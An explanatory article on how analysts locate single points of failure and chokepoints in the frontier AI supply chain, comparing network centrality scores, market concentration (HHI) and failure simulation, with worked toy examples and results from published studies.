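# Finding single points of failure in the frontier AI supply chain

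## The supply chain behind a frontier AI model, and what a single point of failure is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training such a model and running it for customers takes electricity, buildings, processors, memory and software, and the firms that provide these have suppliers of their own. These resources and firms form the AI supply chain. *Supply chain* (Brackett 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, defines it as the physical and virtual resources needed to develop and deploy AI models. Brackett adds that policymakers have not settled where the chain ends. If they define it too broadly, they are left without priorities, and if they define it too narrowly, they overlook real risks. Specialists also divide the chain differently. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, uses five layers, from hardware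 to applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses eight, because it also includes raw materials and energy at one end and phones and robots at the other.

Several parts of this chain have only one or two suppliers in the world. An accident, a war or an export ban affecting one of those suppliers could hold up much of the industry. Identifying those parts is harder than it sounds, and it helps to start with a single model.

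### One model, traced back to its inputs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most business software reaches it through a model API, a paid connection to a model that runs on its provider's computers. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists three places to buy access: OpenAI's own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service. All three sell access to the same weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead at this step.

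OpenAI trained Astra's weights on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. This is presumably the Abilene site, where OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Cloud companies rent out computing power of this kind, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

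Nvidia designed the processors, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and it sells most of the world's supply of AI processors. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named the company's Grace Blackwell systems as Astra's training hardware. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) says that the fastest version of the finished model also runs on Blackwell chips, so Nvidia supplies chips for both training and running Astra.

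Nvidia designs these chips, and other companies manufacture them. The processor is made by a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan leads the foundry business by a wide margin. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix of South Korea is the leading HBM supplier, and Samsung and the American firm Micron are the only other large ones. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a process it calls CoWoS.

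The foundry has suppliers too. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* explains that no rival has commercialised an alternative. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, are the leading makers of design software, which engineers use to lay out a chip and test it before it is manufactured. Five firms, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco, supply about nine-tenths of wafers, the thin silicon discs on which a foundry builds its circuits. Foundries also need a steady flow of very pure gases to etch patterns, clean chambers and cool wafers. Linde and Air Liquide are among the big suppliers.

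All of this depends on refined minerals and electricity. Refining turns ore and industrial by-products into material pure enough for electronics, and Rhodium Group counts China as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials. Electricity runs both the processors and the factories. At Abilene, the computing equipment alone can draw 824 megawatts, and the site has two substations and its own gas turbines. No firm leads in electricity the way ASML leads in lithography, because each site depends on its local grid. China leads among countries, and Rhodium expects it to have more than twice as much electricity available for data centres as the United States by 2030.

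### From a chain to a network

"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for this. OpenAI has several clouds, TSMC has many customers, and the natural way to draw the whole thing is as a network. Each element is a node. Each dependency is an edge, an arrow from supplier to buyer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, write this in the standard notation of graph theory,

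$$G = (V, E),$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes, $E$ is the set of edges, and $(u,v) \in E$ means that $u$ supplies $v$. Upstream is the direction of the raw inputs and downstream the direction of the final user. The descendants of a node are all the nodes that someone can reach from it by following arrows. ASML's descendants include TSMC, Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI and a law firm that uses Astra to draft contracts, though ASML has no dealings with the law firm.

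Some links in the supply chain form loops. ASML has bought a stake in Mistral, a French model developer several steps downstream of it. Harris quotes an OpenAI engineer who says Astra can write fast low-level programs for Nvidia's processors, which means the model makes the hardware it runs on more useful. Cen and colleagues point out that "upstream" has no clear meaning inside such a loop, so any method that relies on a strict order of suppliers needs a way to handle loops.

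Before drawing a map of the supply chain, an analyst has to decide what a node is, because that choice affects which single points of failure appear. Cen and colleagues use organisations. On a map like theirs, TSMC is one node that combines its foundry work and its packaging. On a map of factories, TSMC is many nodes, some of which could cover for others. On a map of products, Nvidia's current and previous processors are separate nodes and partial substitutes for each other.

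A layer of the chain can look dispersed by firm but concentrated by country. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration at each layer. He found that no model provider had even a fifth of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Yet Chinese and American organisations released 147 of the 164 frontier models in his sample for 2025, so the model layer is nearly a duopoly by country. Trade statistics can also mislead. Global Trade Review's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain* reported a ranking by the credit insurer Atradius in which the largest exporters of AI-enabling goods are China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States, in that order. Hong Kong has no leading-edge foundry and comes second mainly because goods pass through it.

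Which of these maps to use depends on the kind of disruption being studied. An earthquake or a fire hits a factory, a bankruptcy or a sanction hits a firm, a design flaw hits a product, and an export ban or a blockade hits a country.

### Needed inputs and replaceable inputs

An arrow from supplier to buyer leaves out the most important thing about the dependency, which is what happens when the supply stops. Some inputs are all needed together. A processor without memory is useless, and so is memory without a processor. Other inputs can stand in for each other, like memory from SK Hynix and memory from Samsung. A simple formula for the output of finished AI chips has both kinds in it:

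$$\text{AI chips} = \min\left(L,\; M_1 + M_2 + M_3,\; P\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of processors the foundry delivers, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the sets of memory from the three HBM suppliers, and $P$ is the number of chips the packaging lines can join. Economists call the terms inside the min complements and the terms inside the sum substitutes. Suppose processors, total memory and packaging all stand at 100, and the smallest memory supplier provides 15, roughly Micron's share. If that supplier stops, output falls to 85 and recovers as the other two expand. If packaging stops, output falls to zero, and extra processors or memory don't help. Packaging and memory as a category are both essential inputs, although no single memory supplier is essential.

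Price is a poor guide to which inputs are essential. Akimitsu shows why with a standard result from cost theory. Let $C$ be the cost of making one unit of a product, $p_i$ the price of input $i$ and $x_i$ the amount of it in each unit. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{C},$$

so a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price adds 0.01% to the cost of the chip. Nobody would notice. But if the chip needs the metal and the metal runs out, there is no chip at any price. Germanium has this character one step along, in the optical fibre that links the processors in a data centre. Rhodium Group warns that a squeeze on this minor by-product of zinc, most of which China produces, could stall the construction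 of data centres.

Real cases are more complicated than a min and a sum. AMD sells processors that compete with Nvidia's, but developers have built years of work on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and switching takes time. HBM used to follow common industry standards, but the OECD notes that Nvidia has begun to use custom versions, which makes one supplier's memory a worse replacement for another's. Substitutes can also share a supplier further up the chain. Google designs its own AI processors as an alternative to Nvidia's, but TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, so switching processors probably wouldn't protect a buyer against trouble at TSMC.

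The opposite mistake is to assume that buyers are stuck with a dominant supplier. Japan makes 88% of wafer handlers, the machines that move silicon discs around a factory, according to the data behind Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which date from about 2021. But the machines are relatively simple, and firms in five other countries also make them and could probably expand. Lin's point does not depend on the exact figure. Much of the disagreement about which nodes matter is over whether two suppliers are substitutes, so that their capacities add up, or are both needed, so that the smaller capacity limits output. The disagreement is also over what period to consider, because almost everything has a substitute given ten years.

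### Single points of failure and chokepoints

A single point of failure is a node whose loss alone stops most of the output that depends on it before a substitute can be found. Whether a node qualifies therefore depends on the output and the time limit chosen. If ASML stopped work tomorrow, Astra would still answer questions because its processors already exist, and TSMC would still make chips with the machines it has. New factory capacity would be affected first, then the existing machines, which degrade and eventually fail without servicing and spare parts. A data centre that loses all its power, by contrast, stops at once, though a provider with other sites can shift at least some of the work. ASML is a single point of failure for the growth of chip production over several years, but not for this week's supply of chatbot answers, because buffers (stock, spare capacity, recycling) can keep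 output going for a time after a supplier is lost.

A chokepoint is a node in a network whose controller can watch others or cut them off. The idea comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that states with authority over the central nodes of global networks can use them in both ways. A chokepoint is therefore defined by the control it gives, and a single point of failure by the damage its failure would cause. People often use the terms interchangeably, probably because the famous examples fit both definitions. ASML is one such example, and China's refining of gallium, a metal that some specialised chips need, is another. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium supply. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

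Many nodes pass only one of the two tests, fragility and control. Brackett observes that nearly every AI system depends on open-source software libraries, which outside programmers maintain and anyone may copy. A serious fault in a widely used library could stop many services at once, but its maintainers have no control over any particular user because they cannot take back the copies people already have.

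Control without fragility is common at the other end of the chain. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its model Fable 5 days after launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown. According to Rhodium Group, the shutdown affected every user. Whoever can switch off a model for all its users controls a chokepoint, but many users could turn to a competing model, and the rest of the industry kept operating.

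A supplier whose loss would do great damage can also be in one country while another country controls access to it. The loss of TSMC's factories, which are mostly in Taiwan, would do enormous harm. But the United States drove the restrictions that have progressively shut Chinese AI chip designers out of foreign foundries since 2020. It could do so because the foundries depend on American tools and software. That kind of power has limits because, as RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* points out, no region has a complete semiconductor chain of its own. This dependence gives each government leverage over others but also deters it from pressing too hard.

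### What to look for, and three ways of finding it

The distinction leads to two practical questions. One is which nodes suit oversight, meaning that a regulator could use them to see who is building what, or to attach conditions to it. The other is which nodes would be most damaging to lose, whether because of an accident or because a government withheld their output. The answers can differ. Closing a gallium refinery could do a lot of damage, but a regulator couldn't tell from its order book who is training a large model. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented 100,000 processors, which makes it useful for oversight even if the customer could switch to another provider next year.

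Researchers have three competing methods for finding important nodes. Network centrality scores each node by its position in the network, for instance by how many other nodes it supplies or how many supply routes pass through it. Market concentration measures how few suppliers share each step of the chain, ideally with a check on whether buyers have any alternative. Simulated failure removes a node from a model of production and calculates how much output is lost as the shortage spreads.

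The three methods pick different nodes mainly because they treat the min and the sum differently. The arrows on a centrality map usually don't show whether an input is essential. A concentration index describes the suppliers inside one sum and leaves out the other terms of the min. A simulation needs both the min and the sum, so whoever builds it has to find out, or guess, which inputs each producer can do without.

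## The case for network centrality

An analyst can compute a centrality score from just a list of who supplies whom, without data on prices, inventories, market shares or how a chip is made. This is the method's main attraction, since companies often announce partnerships and large orders but rarely publish how many weeks of memory they have in stock.

A map of suppliers also shows indirect ties, such as the one between ASML and the law firm that uses Astra. Companies see little of the supply chain beyond their own contractual partners, a limit that Cen and colleagues describe with the borrowed phrase "accountability horizon". An analyst with a map can follow the arrows past that limit in seconds, without guessing in advance where problems will occur.

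Experiments also provide evidence that position matters. In the best-known one, published in 2000 as *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási generated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, all nodes had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had many. The researchers deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between those that remained. Deleting 5% of the nodes at random did not change this average in the scale-free network. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it, and deleting about 18% in the same way broke the network into isolated fragments.

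Real networks behaved the same way. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, path lengths stayed the same when a random 2.5% of nodes were removed, but more than tripled when the 2.5% with the most links were removed. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, by Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, found the same weakness using a different measure of how well a network holds together, and also found it in networks whose nodes form tight local clusters.

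The AI industry looks like the uneven kind of network. On the map that Cen and colleagues drew from public documents, the best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the ties between companies. So it's reasonable to expect that the industry depends on a few hubs, and that we can find them with a centrality score.

The weak step in this argument is the move from communication to production. Albert and colleagues measured whether nodes could still reach each other, which is the right measure for the Internet because a message can take any route that exists. But a foundry that has run out of lithography machines can't use extra wafers instead, however many routes are open to it. In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási note that robustness almost always has a dynamical component and that they deal only with the shape of the network.

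### Six scores on a ten-node network

A toy version of the supply chain makes it easier to see what the common scores do. S is a lithography maker and supplies F, a foundry. F and two memory makers, H1 and H2, supply P, which does the packaging. P supplies three clouds, C1, C2 and C3. The first two clouds serve a lab called L1, and the last two serve a lab called L2. In the notation of arrows:

$$S \to F; \quad F, H_1, H_2 \to P; \quad P \to C_1, C_2, C_3; \quad C_1, C_2 \to L_1; \quad C_2, C_3 \to L_2$$

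Suppose that S, F and P have no rivals, and that H1 and H2 could each replace the other in time. Once the existing machines wear out, losing any one of S, F or P would leave the clouds with no new chips, but losing H1 alone would not. A good score for finding single points of failure should therefore rank S, F and P at the top, with the two memory makers below them.

For the formulas, let $A_{uv} = 1$ if $u$ supplies $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be the number of nodes.

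Degree is the number of direct ties, counting both suppliers and customers:

$$k(v) = k_{in}(v) + k_{out}(v) = \sum_u A_{uv} + \sum_u A_{vu}$$

P has three suppliers and three customers, so its degree is 6. S has one customer and a degree of 1. Albert and colleagues used degree to choose which hubs to delete. Companies that deal with many others score high, and nothing more than one step away affects the score.

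Betweenness looks at the whole network. For every pair of other nodes $s$ and $t$, it asks what share of the shortest paths from $s$ to $t$ run through $v$, and adds up the shares:

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Four nodes lie upstream of P and five lie downstream, and every path from one group to the other goes through P, so P scores 4 × 5 = 20. F lies only on the paths from S to six other nodes, so it scores 6. Each of the two labs that C2 serves can also be reached through one other cloud. Five nodes have paths to these labs, and half of those paths go through C2, so it scores 5 × 2 × ½ = 5.

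S scores 0, although the whole chain depends on it. Nothing in the example supplies S, so no path can pass through it. Any node at the start of a directed map scores 0 for the same reason. ASML's betweenness therefore depends on whether the map includes ASML's own suppliers, such as the optics company Carl Zeiss.

The number of descendants avoids that problem. It counts everything that lies downstream:

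$$D(v) = \#\{w \neq v : \text{some path of arrows leads from } v \text{ to } w\}$$

S correctly comes first with 7. But F, H1 and H2 all score 6, even though only the memory makers have a rival, because the count includes every node a supplier reaches, whether or not that node could get the same thing elsewhere. Analysts often stop counting after two steps to keep the numbers manageable. That is a bad idea in this example, because S drops from 7 to 2, level with C2.

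Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, devised PageRank to rank web pages. It imagines someone who wanders through the network at random. With probability $d$, usually 0.85, the wanderer follows one of the arrows leading out of the current node, and otherwise jumps to a node picked at random. A node's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there:

$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_u A_{uv} \frac{R(u)}{k_{out}(u)}$$

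By convention, a node with no outgoing arrows gets an arrow to every node, so that the wanderer can't get stuck. On the web, an arrow is a link, which is a kind of endorsement of the page it points to. On a supply map, an arrow is a delivery, so the wanderer moves downstream with the goods and ends up at the customers. Each lab therefore scores 0.16 and S scores 0.04. If the analyst reverses every arrow, so that it points from buyer to supplier, the wanderer moves upstream, and S rises to 0.14 while each lab falls to 0.05. The first version finds where supplies collect and the second finds the suppliers everyone ultimately depends on, so a PageRank figure for a supply chain means little unless the reader knows which way the arrows run.

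SpringRank measures how far upstream a node is. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, treat each edge as a spring that is at rest when the supplier sits exactly one unit above its customer. The ranks $s_i$ are the heights at which the springs hold the least energy:

$$H(s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} (s_i - s_j - 1)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero places each node at the average of the positions one unit above each of its customers and one unit below each of its suppliers. In the example, all the springs can relax completely, with the labs at 0, the clouds at 1, P at 2, F and the memory makers at 3, and S at 4. (Only the differences matter, so any constant can be added to all the ranks.) If the network contains loops, some springs stay stretched, but the ranks still exist, so the method suits a supply chain in which ASML part-owns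 a model developer. De Bacco and colleagues tested it on animal dominance, academic hiring and sports leagues, where the goal is to measure height in the hierarchy. In a supply chain, a higher rank does not necessarily mean greater importance. Because the rule takes an average, a supplier with one customer can rank as high as a supplier with a hundred.

The last score is cross-community degree. An algorithm first sorts the nodes into communities, and the score then counts how many of a node's neighbours belong to a different community $c$ from its own:

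$$X(v) = \#\{u : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v,\; c(u) \neq c(v)\}$$

The usual way to find communities is to look for the grouping with the highest modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{u,v} \left( W_{uv} - \frac{k_u k_v}{2m} \right) \delta(c_u, c_v),$$

where $W$ records ties without direction, $m$ is the number of ties and $\delta$ is 1 when both nodes are in the same community. Modularity is high when communities have many more internal ties than chance would produce. High cross-community scores go to nodes that bridge groups. If the hardware makers form one community in the example and the clouds and labs form another, P has three neighbours on the other side, each cloud has one and everybody else has none.

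| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Descendants | Within two steps | PageRank | PageRank, arrows reversed | SpringRank | Cross-community degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (lithography) | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4 | 0 |
| F (foundry) | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 3 | 0 |
| H1, H2 (memory) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 3 | 0 |
| P (packaging) | 6 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 2 | 3 |
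| C1, C3 (clouds) | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| C2 (cloud) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| L1, L2 (labs) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the scores correctly identify P, but none ranks S, F and P above the memory makers. Betweenness comes closest to separating the foundry (6) from the memory makers (0), but F scores 6 only because S is upstream of it. If the analyst had left S off the map, F, H1 and H2 would each have one arrow into P and no other ties, so any possible score based only on the map would have to rate them equally. The packager can keep working without H1 but not without F because of what each one supplies, which the arrows don't show.

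The deletion test has the same trouble. Take away either S or H1, and the other nine nodes stay connected.

### Which companies the scores pick out

Cen and colleagues computed all six scores on a map of the real industry. They began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Alibaba, Huawei and Nvidia. For each provider and each month since November 2022, their software searches Google for the provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". Each search keeps up to 15 results from the open web, and extra searches keep up to 5 each from TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. An OpenAI language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then processes every page twice. It extracts each pair of organisations the page connects and labels the tie by type, direction and status. The types include supply (called "provision" in the dataset), investment, ownership and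 partnership.

The raw output was messy and needed a lot of cleaning. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation, turning DeepMind and Alphabet into Google, for instance. They removed individual people, rivalries, relationships that had ended, and any organisation that appeared fewer than three times. They also counted repeated reports of the same tie within a month as one edge. This reduced 15,406 names and about 100,000 extracted relationships to 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges, covering the period up to October 2026.

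| Score | Highest-scoring actors |
|---|---|
| Degree | Google 1,345; Nvidia 1,163; Microsoft 1,031; OpenAI 981; Anthropic 771 |
| Betweenness (0 to 1) | Google 0.163; Nvidia 0.120; Microsoft 0.115; OpenAI 0.086; Anthropic 0.071 |
| PageRank | OpenAI 0.051; Nvidia 0.044; Google 0.044; Anthropic 0.041; Microsoft 0.034 |
| Descendants within two steps | Nvidia 1,817; Google 1,773; Microsoft 1,737; Amazon 1,660; Anthropic 1,598 |
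| SpringRank, supply ties only | TSMC 1.60; Groq 1.41; Crusoe 1.25; GMI Cloud 1.19; IREN 1.16 |
| Cross-community degree | Google 574; OpenAI 496; Microsoft 459; Nvidia 443; Anthropic 350 |
| Cross-community degree, computing hardware only | Nvidia 165; AMD 48; Microsoft 46; Google 46; Amazon 33 |

(The rows for betweenness, PageRank and descendants compare only the fifteen actors with the highest degree.)

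TSMC has the highest SpringRank of any actor on the map with a reasonable number of ties. It isn't among the top fifteen by degree, the last of which is xAI with 206. It ranks eighth in cross-community degree for computing hardware, with 27 against Nvidia's 165, behind several companies that are mainly customers for the chips TSMC makes. This pattern is expected because TSMC sells to a modest number of chip designers, who sell to everybody else, so it has few direct ties but is far upstream.

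SpringRank's success with TSMC is less impressive given the rest of its ranking. Groq, which designs AI chips, and Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN, which build data centres or rent out processors, all rank above Broadcom, which is sixth. Nvidia isn't in the top six. A customer of GMI Cloud could presumably rent similar machines from someone else. These companies rank high because they appear in the documents mostly as sellers, while the United States, India and American federal agencies, which appear mostly as buyers, are at the bottom. The ranking gives a believable picture of who is upstream of whom, but a high rank alone doesn't identify the suppliers that others can't replace.

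PageRank follows the same pattern as in the toy network. OpenAI ranks first, which fits its position as a recipient of other companies' chips, cloud capacity and money. When Cen and colleagues kept only supply ties, Nvidia ranked fourth by degree but eighth by PageRank among the fifteen best-connected actors. Its PageRank was lower than that of Snowflake, a data-storage company, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models.

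PageRank is even harder to interpret on the map with all types of tie, because the direction of an arrow depends on the type of tie. A supply arrow runs from supplier to user. But when one company simply builds on another's product, the dataset records a "one-sided dependency", with an arrow from user to supplier. For example, SK Hynix uses Nvidia's software to simulate its factories, so the dataset has an arrow from the SK group to Nvidia. A sale of the same software would count as supply, and the arrow would point the other way. The supply-only rankings avoid this problem.

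The descendant count has a different weakness: it barely separates the leaders. Google has more than six times the degree of xAI, which is fifteenth on the list, but only about one and a half times as many descendants. Counting only supply ties, Google reaches 1,019 actors within two steps, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017. In a network this dense, any actor with a few well-connected customers reaches a large part of it in very few steps.

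Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints using cross-community degree, the number of ties a node has to other communities. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of the highest scorers because they connect separate groups. One community centers on OpenAI and Microsoft, another on Anthropic and Amazon, and a third on the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. However, about 55% of all ties cross from one community to another, so cross-community degree is not very different from total degree, and it's no surprise that the same names lead both rankings. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond what total degree already provided.

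### How much of the industry the map captures

ASML appears in none of these lists, most likely because the searches start from model providers and coverage thins out with distance from them. An order from TSMC to ASML would enter the dataset only if a page about, say, Nvidia or Mistral mentioned it. Cen and colleagues say that their rankings are skewed in this way, and that the choice of starting companies is probably their most important design decision. They could add chipmakers and equipment makers to the starting points without changing the software. Until they do, ASML's absence from a ranking is not evidence that it matters less than Snowflake.

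The sources are also all public and mostly in English, and Google ranked them as it would for a user in San Francisco. They exclude confidential contracts, and press releases can exaggerate. About 80% of the edges rest on a single document. Coverage is probably worst for Chinese suppliers and makers of industrial materials, since TechCrunch rarely writes about products like gas purifiers.

An edge records that a tie was reported but does not measure its size. AMD's sale of 30,000 AI processors to Oracle adds one edge in the month of the report, and so does ByteDance's supply of a language model for a car dashboard. Microsoft and OpenAI have a tie in all 48 months of the data, so their relationship weighs heavily, partly because journalists write about it so often. A supplier whose ten-year contracts get little coverage will therefore look less important than a company that announces a partnership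 every week.

To test the extraction's accuracy, Cen and colleagues picked 50 relationships at random and compared them with their sources. They checked the article's title, the names of both actors, and the type and status of the tie. Forty-five were right on all five points. Four could not be checked, mostly because the page or the relevant text had disappeared, and one listed a completed investment as proposed. This is a good result for an automated pipeline, but the sample is small and the check can detect only false ties, not missing ones. It also didn't cover the direction of the ties. PageRank, SpringRank and the descendant counts all depend on direction, so the check is weaker evidence for them than for degree.

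### Betweenness among chip companies

A smaller map with a different starting point gives a very different list. Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026), in *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain*, started from large listed chip companies and took their suppliers and customers from a Bloomberg database. The database draws on company filings, news and private communications, and it estimates how much of each company's revenue depends on each customer. Their network has 122 companies and 140 links. They ranked the companies by betweenness and used two statistical methods to find where the scores drop off. One method put the cut after fifteen companies and the other after eight. They chose eight:

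| Company | What it supplies | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 4,850 |
| Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA) | Design software | 2,848 |
| Cadence | Design software | 2,441 |
| Synopsys | Design software | 2,378 |
| Tokyo Electron | Factory equipment | 2,239 |
| Lam Research | Etching and deposition machines | 1,913 |
| Nvidia | AI processors | 1,756 |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 1,201 |

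This is a strong result for a method that used 140 arrows. TSMC comes first by a wide margin, and the list includes ASML and design software, which people outside the industry tend to forget. SK Hynix, the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, is tenth. None of the six companies other than TSMC and Nvidia appears in the top five of any of Cen and colleagues' rankings. Nvidia has four direct partners on this map and well over a thousand ties on theirs. Both teams did competent network analysis, and their answers differ mainly because they started looking in different places.

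The order within the eight is harder to defend. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, comes last, while Mentor, the smallest of the eight by revenue and one of three large suppliers of design software, comes second. One reason may be that the scores ignore the direction of supply. In a directed network of 122 companies without loops, a company's betweenness could not exceed 60 × 61 = 3,660, which would require 60 companies upstream of it and the other 61 downstream. TSMC's score is 4,850. Loops could raise the limit, but a network with so few links probably doesn't have enough of them to explain that score.

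If the measure ignores direction, it counts a supplier as lying between any two of its own customers. Mentor has 24 partners on this map, none of whom deal with each other, so it gets 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 points from those pairs alone, even though nothing travels from one customer to another through Mentor. The points do reflect those companies' shared reliance on Mentor, but degree shows this more simply by counting Mentor's partners.

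Graham and colleagues checked whether other scores produced similar rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Betweenness agreed well with the number of customers (0.86) and with PageRank (0.84), but less well with the number of suppliers (0.60). It had no correlation with eigenvector centrality (0.00), which rates a company by the scores of its neighbours. Weighting the customers by the value of the business cut the agreement from 0.86 to 0.29. The ranking on this map therefore depends a good deal on which score the analyst picks and whether it accounts for the size of each link.

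After measuring betweenness, Graham and colleagues conducted case studies and sorted the eight companies with a version of the Kraljic matrix, a purchasing tool from 1983 that classifies what a company buys by its effect on profit and the risk to its supply. Their version takes the supplier's perspective and classifies each company by how dependent its customers are and how much profit they bring. TSMC and ASML scored high on both, and the authors conclude that these two are the most critical bottlenecks. Lam Research and Mentor have dependent customers who bring in less profit. Nvidia and Tokyo Electron have profitable customers who are less dependent. They classified Cadence and Synopsys as "non-critical" on the grounds that their customers have alternatives.

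That last judgement is debatable, because the same case studies describe Synopsys's tools as deeply embedded in its customers' work and costly to replace. Still, considering whether customers could buy elsewhere changed the ranking considerably. ASML moved from eighth place to the top pair, and the third- and fourth-ranked companies moved to the bottom.

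## The case for market concentration and missing substitutes

An analyst can start by asking whether customers could buy elsewhere, without first mapping the supply chain. For each step, such as packaging or gallium refining, the analyst finds out who can do it and what share of the work each supplier does. If one firm does nearly all of it and buyers have no alternative, losing that firm stops the step and everything downstream that needs it.

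One advantage of production shares is that they are available for parts of the chain that journalists ignore. The US Geological Survey publishes gallium output by country every year, so an analysis based on production shares won't miss gallium for lack of press coverage. Market concentration is a sensible place to start looking, but the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge slightly overstates the case when it calls concentrated markets "by definition sources of vulnerability to supply shocks", because a dominant supplier may be easy to replace.

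### Counting suppliers with one number

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is supplier $i$'s share as a fraction of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI turns the score back into a number of firms:

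$$n = \frac{10{,}000}{HHI}$$

Dividing 10,000 by a market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized suppliers.

High-bandwidth memory makes a good worked example. Akimitsu gives the leading firm about 57% of the market and the three-firm market as a whole a score of 4,174. The only whole percentages for the other two firms that fit both figures are 22 and 21:

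$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

That score is what 2.4 equally sized suppliers would produce. If the smallest firm had 15% and the middle one 28%, the score would be 4,258, so the leader's share matters far more than how the other two split the rest.

### From models to minerals

Akimitsu scored every part of the chain he could find data for, using figures as of July 2026. He used published world or national totals for each market and squared only the shares of suppliers named in the source. This treats the rest of the market as many tiny suppliers, so each score is a lower bound.

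He also gave every figure one of four confidence labels. "Measured" figures come from a primary count or an official statistic, such as gallium output by country. "Derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something he could not observe, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed computing capacity.

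| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model usage | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | firm |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 | firm |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 | firm |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | firm |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 | country |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | firm |
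| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 | country |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 | country |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | country |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 | firm |

Akimitsu concludes that markets are much more concentrated further up the supply chain, while public debate focuses on models, the least concentrated layer. He adds that antitrust authorities can block a merger between cloud companies but can do little about the worst cases, such as EUV machines, because they can't create a second manufacturer.

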